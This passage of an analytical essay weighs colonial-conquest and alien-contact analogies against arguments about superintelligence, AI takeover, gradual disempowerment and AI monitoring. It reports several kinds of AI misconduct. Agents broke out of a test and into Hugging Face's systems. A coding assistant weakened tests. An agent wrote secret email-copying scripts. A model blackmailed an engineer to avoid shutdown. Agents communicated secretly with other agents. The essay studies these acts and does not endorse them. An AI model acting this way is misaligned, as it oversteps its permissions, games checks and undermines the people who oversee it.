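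But such a library may be less useful than it sounds. Centauri Dreams casts doubt on the idea that an "Encyclopedia Galactica" is waiting for humans to study. Wright and colleagues point out that the Arecibo message is too obscure even for most humans to understand, and that humans still cannot translate what dolphins communicate. They add that medieval scholars given a textbook on nuclear weapons could not have built anything from it without modern physics and engineering.

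A signal could still do harm. Baum and colleagues consider a message that works like a computer virus or persuades humans to build a dangerous device. The senders would need to know a good deal about human computers or psychology, or to send instructions that humans could follow without understanding what they were building.

### The dark forest

Fear is central to *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, every civilisation wants above all to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. None can be sure that another is peaceful, or that a weak one won't suddenly become strong. Each therefore hides from the others and destroys any it finds. Unlike Hawking's argument, this one does not depend on aliens being greedy or resembling Europeans.

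We can write the choice as a comparison of expected losses. Suppose a civilisation has a chance p of being destroyed if it leaves a neighbour alone, and a chance q of being destroyed because it struck first. The second might happen if the strike left survivors or revealed the attacker's position to somebody else. If L is the loss from being destroyed, c the cost of the strike and V the value of having the neighbour alive, striking makes sense when

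pL > qL + c + V, or p > q + (c + V)/L

If L is enormous, the last term is close to zero and the choice depends on whether p is larger than q. A 1 per cent chance that the neighbour is deadly would justify a strike that carried no risk, but not one with a 2 per cent chance of getting the attacker destroyed. The argument therefore assumes that a civilisation can destroy its target completely without anyone tracing the attack.

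The weapon may be easy to build. According to the StarTalk episode description, a ship able to travel at a fraction of the speed of light is also a devastating weapon. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as 100,000 one-megaton bombs release.

Making sure that an attack succeeds is much harder. An observer 1,000 light years away sees Earth as it was 1,000 years ago, and a weapon moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 10,000 years to arrive. By then, humans would have had 11,000 years to develop since the time observed, and they might have spread to other stars and be able to retaliate.

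The survival of life on Earth is also slight evidence against the dark forest. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years, so a nearby civilisation that wanted to prevent rivals could have sterilised the planet long ago. As with the missing galactic empire, though, we would not be here to observe the opposite outcome, a sterilised Earth. The dark forest is a coherent reason for staying quiet, but it depends on several assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

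### Objections to using colonial history

NASA sponsored workshops in 1991 and 1992 on what a successful SETI search would mean for society. In the resulting Billingham report, which Wright and colleagues quote, the participants warned against relying on historical analogies. They noted that many meetings between human societies had benefited both sides, and that no past event was exactly like detecting aliens. The visits of Makassar sailors to northern Australia support the point about mutual benefit.

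The anthropologist Kathryn Denning objects to any attempt to calculate the danger. She argued in 2013 that a sensible policy must begin by admitting that "we do not know the risks of contact". She also expects that after most kinds of detection, people would react less to the aliens than to images of them from films and other popular culture. Her objection weakens confident predictions of either danger or safety, but governments would still have to decide whether to allow transmissions.

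Some Indigenous studies scholars object to the way SETI researchers use colonial history. A 2018 workshop held by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search for alien signals, led to an issue of the *American Indian Culture and Research Journal* (volume 45, issue 1). Its contributors included Sonya Atalay, William Lempert, David Shorter and Kim TallBear. They criticised ranking societies by intelligence and technology, as colonisers had done to justify taking land, and treating colonialism as something that ended long ago.

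The case histories support part of this criticism. Hawking's comparison reduces the conquest of two continents to one landing and leaves out the Tlaxcalans, who chose to fight beside Cortés, and the Mapuche, who kept their land for centuries. But a fuller history would not be reassuring either, since even the Mapuche suffered epidemics and enslavement.

As an example of how language can narrow people's thinking, Wright and Oman-Reagan cite the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that aliens would have colonised the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" includes the colonisers but not the people they colonised. Wright and Oman-Reagan suggest another possible comparison, with the first people to settle the Pacific islands, who moved into empty land. If most planets have no inhabitants, interstellar settlers might have more in common with those voyagers than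 with Cortés. The comparison is less useful for understanding what happens when settlers find someone already there, as the descendants of Polynesian voyagers did on the Chatham Islands in 1835.

### Danger from rival governments

Humans might also harm one another after contact, even if the aliens did nothing. Wisian and Traphagan argued in 2020 that a government might try to monopolise communication with aliens, hoping to gain a decisive technology, and that rivals might go to war to stop it. They recommended guarding radio telescopes much as governments guard nuclear plants.

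Wright and colleagues reply that such a monopoly would be very hard to achieve. It requires all of the following:

- The signal comes from one of the nearest stars.
- It is meant to communicate something.
- Humans can understand it.
- It contains a lot of information.
- It is strong enough to carry that much detail.
- It is also weak enough that only the largest telescopes can receive it.
- A few exchanges are enough to reveal new physics.
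- The new physics makes a dominating technology possible.
- Humans are advanced enough to build that technology quickly.

If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all nine would hold only 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹). Some of them look much less likely than 80 per cent. Once astronomers knew where to point and which frequency to use, many ordinary satellite dishes could receive the signal. Even the nearest star is four light years away, so a question and its answer would take at least eight years, which would give rivals plenty of time to build their own equipment.

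But Wright and colleagues acknowledge that a government might start a conflict because it wrongly believed a monopoly was possible. They think guards and secrecy would encourage that belief, and recommend publishing SETI data openly and explaining the science to officials in advance. This seems the better policy, though it depends on governments trusting that everyone else has published everything.

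### Which conditions could hold between the stars?

The six conditions that favoured domination on Earth apply very differently to a visit and to a signal.

| Condition | Aliens come here | Only signals arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A large gap | Almost certain | Likely, but of little military use |
| Slow adoption | Very likely | Likely |
| Cheap access | Doubtful | Absent |
| Something worth taking | Doubtful | Nothing they could carry off |
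| A divided opponent | Present, but they may not need it | Present, and a danger in itself |
| Weak restraints | Unknown | Unknown |

Because the gap would be so large, humans would adopt alien technology much more slowly than peoples on Earth adopted each other's. The Mapuche could learn to ride Spanish horses within a few years because they had the same bodies as the Spanish and lived on the same grassland. Humans who captured an alien ship might be no more able to use it than the medieval scholars were to use their textbook.

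Distance would make it hard for a home planet to govern a conquered one. If a commander 50 light years away asked for instructions, the answer would take a century to arrive. Reinforcements would take at least half a century, whereas Spain could replace Cortés's losses within a year. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke concluded in 1962 that colonies around other stars would be independent "whether they wish it or not". To keep control of Earth, aliens or their machines would therefore have to stay here.

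The same delay would make it harder for a home government to restrain its settlers. Settlers in Australia killed many Aboriginal people despite instructions from London, and an alien government that wanted to protect humans might not hear of an attack until decades later.

Destroying humanity would be easier than dominating it, because it would take one successful strike and the aliens would not have to govern any survivors. Aliens could also harm us by accident, without wanting anything from us. The difficulty of the journey and the plentiful resources elsewhere are good reasons to think that aliens are unlikely to come. If they did come, though, their arrival would be evidence that they had the means to make the journey and a reason to make it.

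## The argument applied to advanced AI

An advanced AI would start out on Earth, in computers connected to most of the world's institutions, so distance would not protect humans from it. People worry most about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. Several writers argue from history that humans would lose control to it, using different examples. Some compare it to Cortés and Pizarro, whose small forces took over large states. Others compare humans to gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Still others expect people to hand over control gradually, as Indian rulers did to the East India Company.

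### Small forces and large societies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made the first comparison in a blog post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three commanders began with a tiny fraction of the resources of the regions they attacked. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly, and they knew little about the places they were invading. They also quarrelled with their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's fellow conquerors later fought one another.

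Kokotajlo concluded that it is "occasionally possible" for a few people to seize a huge territory within years. An AI might therefore do the same without any extraordinary new weapon.

Kokotajlo doubted that equipment alone explained the conquests. He thought that if Cortés had given his weapons and horses to 500 local warriors, trained them well and gone home, they would probably have failed to take Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guessed that the Europeans were also more skilled at strategy and diplomacy, because their countrymen had practised on the Canary Islands and the African coast. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but he suggested that higher intelligence might make up for that. He pictured a struggle between two groups of humans in which the group with AI advisers wins, and by the end is taking orders from them.

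In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer the African interior until the nineteenth century, although many societies there had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Inca. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even if an epidemic had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than that. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

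The population records support Kokotajlo on the timing, because a large part of central Mexico's losses came after Tenochtitlan fell. But by then Cortés's army included 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors, by Kokotajlo's count. Kokotajlo treated Cortés's success in recruiting them as a sign of Spanish skill. If Restall is right that local leaders recruited the Spaniards for their own purposes, some of that skill belonged to the Tlaxcalans.

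Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures is weaker. The 39 men on Hispaniola died, Alvarado's march on Quito was a disaster, the Mapuche drove the Spaniards out of seven towns, and Chinese coastal forces twice beat the Portuguese. The three successes he cites were won by commanders from neighbouring kingdoms who had learned from earlier expeditions, so they count as fewer than three independent cases. The claim that such a takeover is "occasionally possible" still holds, because it needs only one example, but the cases don't show how likely one is.

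In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a much longer catalogue, written with help from an AI, of precedents from history and nature for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. His examples of takeover include the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and the Manchus in China. Miller thinks people might bring in an AI during an emergency, as a Ming general brought in the Manchus, and then find they can't remove it.

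Miller's examples come from many unrelated places, which makes them better evidence than the cases of three Iberian commanders. But he chose takeovers that succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often attempts fail. The Manchus were also the less advanced side by most measures. Their victory shows that timing and organisation can matter more than technology, which may be his point, but it doesn't support Tyson's rule.

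An AI would also face a supply problem that Cortés did not. His soldiers could eat Mexican maize, whereas an AI needs electricity, computer chips and maintenance, all of which come from the society it would be fighting. Until robots could do the maintenance, it would need human helpers, as in Kokotajlo's story about advisers. But an AI with access to enough computers could replace its losses by copying itself, while Spanish reinforcements had to cross an ocean.

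### The more intelligent species

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares species instead of societies. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes (Campanella, 2024). Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the planet, and gorillas now have little control over their own future. Russell asks whether humans could keep control in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

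In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell added that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could wipe them out, because nuclear weapons are beyond their comprehension. Humans may be just as unable to describe what a superintelligence could do to them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a detailed account of the disaster, but it also makes the danger harder to assess, because there is no specific scenario to check.

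Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says he knows very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His best example is a baby, whose mother responds to its crying because evolution gave her strong instincts to do so. This suggests that control depends on what the more intelligent side cares about as well as on its intelligence. In 2025 Hinton proposed that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI.

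Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, set out the comparison as an argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the second species argument, and it has four steps:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human goals.
- The AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

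The gorilla comparison treats these steps as one. The first is about capability, while the second and third are about conduct. A highly intelligent system that only answered questions would satisfy the first step without competing with anyone. Ngo also thought the last step depended on how quickly AI developed, how well people understood it, how cautiously they deployed it and whether governments and companies could coordinate.

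Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have much less doubt about any of the steps. In the transcript that accompanies the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that keeping weapons away from an AI would not make it safe. He reasoned that nobody gave humans guns, yet ten thousand people dropped naked on the savanna would eventually develop nuclear weapons. He expects a superintelligence to transform the world for its own purposes, as humans did, and to kill people as a side effect rather than out of hatred.

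That claim describes harm without intent, and it resembles settlers clearing land for sheep more than Pizarro's ambush. Humans needed hundreds of thousands of years to get from the savanna to nuclear weapons, and for most of that time they lived in small groups with stone tools. Their brains changed far less than their shared knowledge. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge, so it might need far less time to make a comparable advance.

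The larger weakness is that only one species has ever risen to such a position. After one success in one trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds probability of success in the next, but it assumes that the next trial will resemble the first. The rise of AI differs from that of humans because people design AI systems, test them before release and control their power supply, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans.

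### Losing control by degrees

The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes, making laws and commanding an army. Miller thinks AI systems could follow the same path if people use them to manage trade, finance or supply chains and then come to depend on them. Control would pass to the AI systems through a series of decisions, none of which would amount to surrender by itself.

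Jan Kulveit and five co-authors developed a more detailed version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture also depends on people to create and pass on ideas. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These losses of influence can also reinforce one another. A firm that no longer needed many workers could use its profits to lobby for laws that favour automation, and a government that no longer needed their taxes would have less reason to refuse.

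A modest advantage could have a large effect over time. Suppose that firms which leave their main decisions to AI begin with 10 per cent of an economy and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. After 50 years they would have about 56 per cent of it. This could happen without anyone voting for it or fighting over it, just as the slow replacement of foragers by farmers in much of Europe need not have been planned.

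In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell described how the process might look to one person. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, and eventually his employer no longer needs him. Russell expects people's abilities to weaken as they do less thinking for themselves, which makes them still more dependent on AI.

People can depend on machines without being dominated by them, as they do with tractors and power stations. Dependence becomes hard to distinguish from domination when a machine makes the decisions and removing it would do more harm than people will accept. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell imagined AI systems taking over the internet to stop anyone switching them off. He thought that shutting down the internet could cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. Much of that harm would deter a shutdown even if the AI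 did nothing to resist.

The Company is an imperfect precedent. Its directors wanted revenue, and it took power from particular rulers who knew they had a rival. In the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe, there may be no such rival to resist. The Company, and later the British Crown, also always needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so Indians had some leverage because they could withhold their cooperation. People in a fully automated economy would have less.

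People might keep other kinds of power. Voters could tax automated firms or reserve certain decisions for humans while they still had the political strength. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one even though the state no longer relied so heavily on its citizens' work. Many other oil states have given their citizens far less say. This suggests the institutions in place before the change matter a great deal.

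### The people at risk are also the builders

AI developers can shape their systems in ways the Mexica could not shape the Spaniards. They choose what the systems learn from, reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, and can test a system before releasing it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made this objection in the museum debate. He said that a model predicts the next word and does not set its own objective: "We say what it wants."

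Russell has proposed that developers use this advantage to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an action would be worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows which is true and can switch the machine off before it does harm, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. The benefit of waiting disappears if the machine becomes certain that it is right, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes.

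Soares doubts that developers have this much control, because they do not write a model's aims into its code. They adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well on the training tasks, a process he compares to growing an organism. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he opened a talk at Harvard with an imagined case in which scientists breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them run factories and weapons. Breeders can choose which crabs reproduce without knowing what the crabs will do. In the museum debate he gave a real example, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. When users have asked it for a program that passes certain tests, it has sometimes made the tests easier.

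Other panellists were less worried. Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches AI at the University of Pennsylvania, described a later stage of training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The Columbia statistician Cynthia Rush said that a model was only a mathematical equation underneath, and that learning from more data would not by itself make it pursue long-term goals. She said someone would have to add separate machinery that let it remember things and take actions. One panellist replied that a house cat is only biochemistry, but so is a tiger. Companies now build the kind of machinery Rush described into systems called agents, which can make decisions and use other software to complete a task.

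Training AI on human writing also affects how well human history applies to it. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell called today's models "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training data wanted to be rich, stay alive and gain power, and he thinks a system that learns to imitate them is likely to acquire the same objectives. Tyson's main objection to Hawking, that aliens would have different chemistry and motives, is weaker when applied to a machine trained on what humans have said and done.

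The human writing that AI models learn from also contains laws, apologies and condemnations of conquest, including Las Casas's. A model trained on it can imitate Pizarro's critics as well as Pizarro, and it could learn to write as people do without wanting what they want. Human history is therefore more relevant to AI than to aliens, but we can't tell from it which humans an AI will resemble.

### Would an intelligent machine seek power?

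Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, thinks the comparison confuses intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social primates, whose status helped them survive and reproduce, and that machines have no such past. LeCun has also observed that the people who seek power over others are often not the most intelligent.

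The usual reply is that power is useful for almost any purpose. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no instinct for survival, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, computing power and access to other systems would also help with many goals.

Alexander Turner and his colleagues gave this reply a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine others. If we assign each outcome a value at random, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so for nine goals out of ten the agent does better by staying on. If staying on makes n outcomes available, the share of goals that favour it is n/(n + 1).

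The result assumes that goals are drawn at random and that the agent pursues its goal perfectly. Developers don't choose goals at random or build perfect agents. They could aim for goals that a system can finish, such as answering one question and then stopping. Keeping options open is also very different from conquest, which takes resources and can fail. The mathematics supports the view that power would be useful to most agents with large goals, but whether an agent would try to seize it depends on its chances of success and on what else it cares about.

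Ben Goertzel, who helped organise research on human-level AI, rejects this way of thinking. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, he suggested that a superintelligence might come to hold compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty". Shapira objected that everyone acts in the same world, so one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, but he admitted that he had tried to convince himself that compassion was the likely result and had not quite managed it.

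### What AI agents did in 2026

By late 2026 the best systems were far ahead of most people in some kinds of work. According to Mint, Russell told an audience in Delhi that November that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important open problems in mathematics within days. He expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in all areas, in one to four years. The heads of the leading companies gave dates between 2027 and 2030, though he said that as an outsider he did not know exactly how much progress they had made. No system was a superintelligence, but companies were already giving agents long tasks without close supervision.

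Some of those agents acted without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, almost a week after the break-in ended. Russell called such events a significant loss of control. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

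The agents' conduct in these events weakens the hope that an AI will stay within its limits unless told to leave them. Paul Cragg, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, said that an agent works to complete its task and does not reliably understand boundaries that a human employee would take for granted. On this reading, the agents had no wish to rule anyone. But the coffee argument does not require such a wish. It predicts that a system will take access and resources when they help with its task, as some agents did.

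The incidents are poor evidence that AI systems seek lasting control. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack as part of a skills test, though it had not chosen the target, and people regained control afterwards. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July agents met part of that definition for a few days, but domination would require them to have kept what they took.

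We also can't work out from these reports how often agents overstep. ITPro mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. Ten thousand breaches would be one in every 100 tasks if the agents had carried out a million tasks, but one in every 100,000 if they had carried out a billion. Companies may also miss incidents or keep them private, so the record may be uneven, like the records of contact left by survivors and conquerors.

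A less dramatic incident shows more about how well developers understand what they build. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company suspected but was not sure that the cause was training meant to protect models from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to take over the system reading it. If so, safety training may have taught the model to do something unsafe.

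Russell goes further and says researchers know "for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. He cites experiments in which a model found compromising emails from the engineer who was due to switch it off, and blackmailed him. The researchers had designed those situations to test whether the model would do this. The results show that a model can resort to blackmail, but not that it has an instinct for self-preservation. It may have been following a familiar plot from the human stories in its training data, though the blackmail would harm a real engineer either way.

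### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that warnings about superintelligence confuse capability with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors did 50,000 years ago, but far more power because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. In the same way, they argue, a very capable AI would not be powerful until people connected it to machines, money and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to do this slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

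American banks' response to the July incident offers some support for this view. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks limited what their own agents could reach, how long the agents could keep working and which passwords they could use. Some also made plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. In the human cases, the equivalent would be denying a capable newcomer easy access and supplies.

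The same report also shows how quickly people hand power to agents. All the major American banks already use them in areas such as payments and wealth management. The agents in July used their capabilities to gain access that nobody had given them, much as Cortés turned a small expedition into control of a capital. Capability and power remain distinct as long as the barriers between them are stronger than the system trying to get through. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these barriers deserve as much attention as the system's intelligence, but a more capable system will also be better at finding gaps in them.

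### Could trade keep the peace?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest making peace profitable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals could be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does. The following figures are invented, with the humans' result first in each pair:

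| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans try to shut AI down | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by shutting it down and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choices, so both sides attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 from peace.

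Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty, and each completed deal would give them a reason to expect the next. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 4. Attacking such a partner is then no longer the better choice, and peace becomes stable once each side trusts the other to keep it. It is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting.

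Spain's dealings with the Mapuche and the Comanche worked in much this way. Both peoples kept their land while they were dangerous to fight and useful to trade with, and lost it when industrial armies made conquest easy. Likewise, in the table, trade worth 5 would not restrain a stronger AI that could expect 6 from an attack. An AI that could do all human work more cheaply might also gain very little from trading with people.

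Courts can enforce contracts only while someone has the power to back their rulings. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them. Legal rights for AIs could also speed up the gradual loss of human control by letting AIs accumulate wealth that would otherwise belong to people. The proposal seems most useful while AIs are strong enough to be worth bargaining with and humans can still enforce the bargain.

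### Humans with AI on their side

Humans might also keep up by using AI themselves. The Mapuche had to capture horses and the Ethiopians had to buy rifles from rival powers, whereas companies sell AI to anyone who can pay. Schmidt expects people will eventually use AI to control AI. If each new system faces many slightly weaker ones that work for humans, it may never get far enough ahead to take over.

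A horse captured from the Spanish had no loyalty to Spain, but an AI used to guard against another AI may be a copy of it, or may have learned from the same data and share its faults. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the monitors are copies of one model and make identical mistakes, 10 per cent will still get through. Galton's problem applies here too, because monitors with a shared origin, like conquests with a shared origin, can't be counted as independent.

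AI monitors might also cooperate with the systems they watch. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reports that the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September included agents secretly communicating with other agents. Developers can reduce the danger by using models from different companies, older models whose behaviour they know well, and checks that do not rely on AI.

Even if AI stayed obedient, it could give some humans power over others. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, warned in the museum debate that a tiny number of unelected people could end up controlling AI and the decisions it makes about jobs and health care. A government or company with much better AI than its rivals would be a more advanced human group facing less advanced ones, so the historical argument would apply without analogies to gorillas or aliens. The weaker side's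 chances of catching up would depend partly on whether it could get the chips and electricity to run its own systems, just as catching up once depended on factories.

### Tyson's call for a treaty

Tyson gave his view of superintelligence on 17 March 2026, while moderating the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He told the audience at the start that he was part of a class action against Anthropic for using pirated copies of his books. At the end, he said he had to agree with Soares about AI that surpasses human intelligence. "That branch of AI is lethal," he said, and no one should build it. He wanted everyone to agree to this by treaty, while work continued on AI for medicine and other uses.

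Tyson's precedent was mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. He did not mention Columbus or any other conquest. He thinks mutual assured destruction led the two sides to negotiate, because each understood that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and he expects the dangers of superintelligence to have the same effect as they become more real. In September, when TMZ asked him about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity within a few years, he again called on company heads and world leaders to prevent mutual assured destruction and defended AI's other uses.

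Tyson's case for a treaty is consistent with what he has said about aliens. He doubts that we can infer from colonial history how another kind of intelligence would behave, and his case does not depend on that inference. It requires only that the danger be great enough, and shared widely enough, that no country gains by going ahead.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. The superpowers negotiated limits on their weapons after the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A government that builds superintelligence may believe that its own version will be safe, and people may not survive a demonstration that it is wrong. A second difference is that nobody expected a nuclear war to bring benefits such as cures for diseases, while each step towards superintelligence except the last could bring profits and military advantages.

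Soares thinks a ban on the race to build ever more intelligent systems would be easier than nuclear arms control, because countries could keep self-driving cars, drug discovery and even autonomous weapons. Inspectors would still have to decide which systems the ban covered, whereas nuclear negotiators could count missiles.
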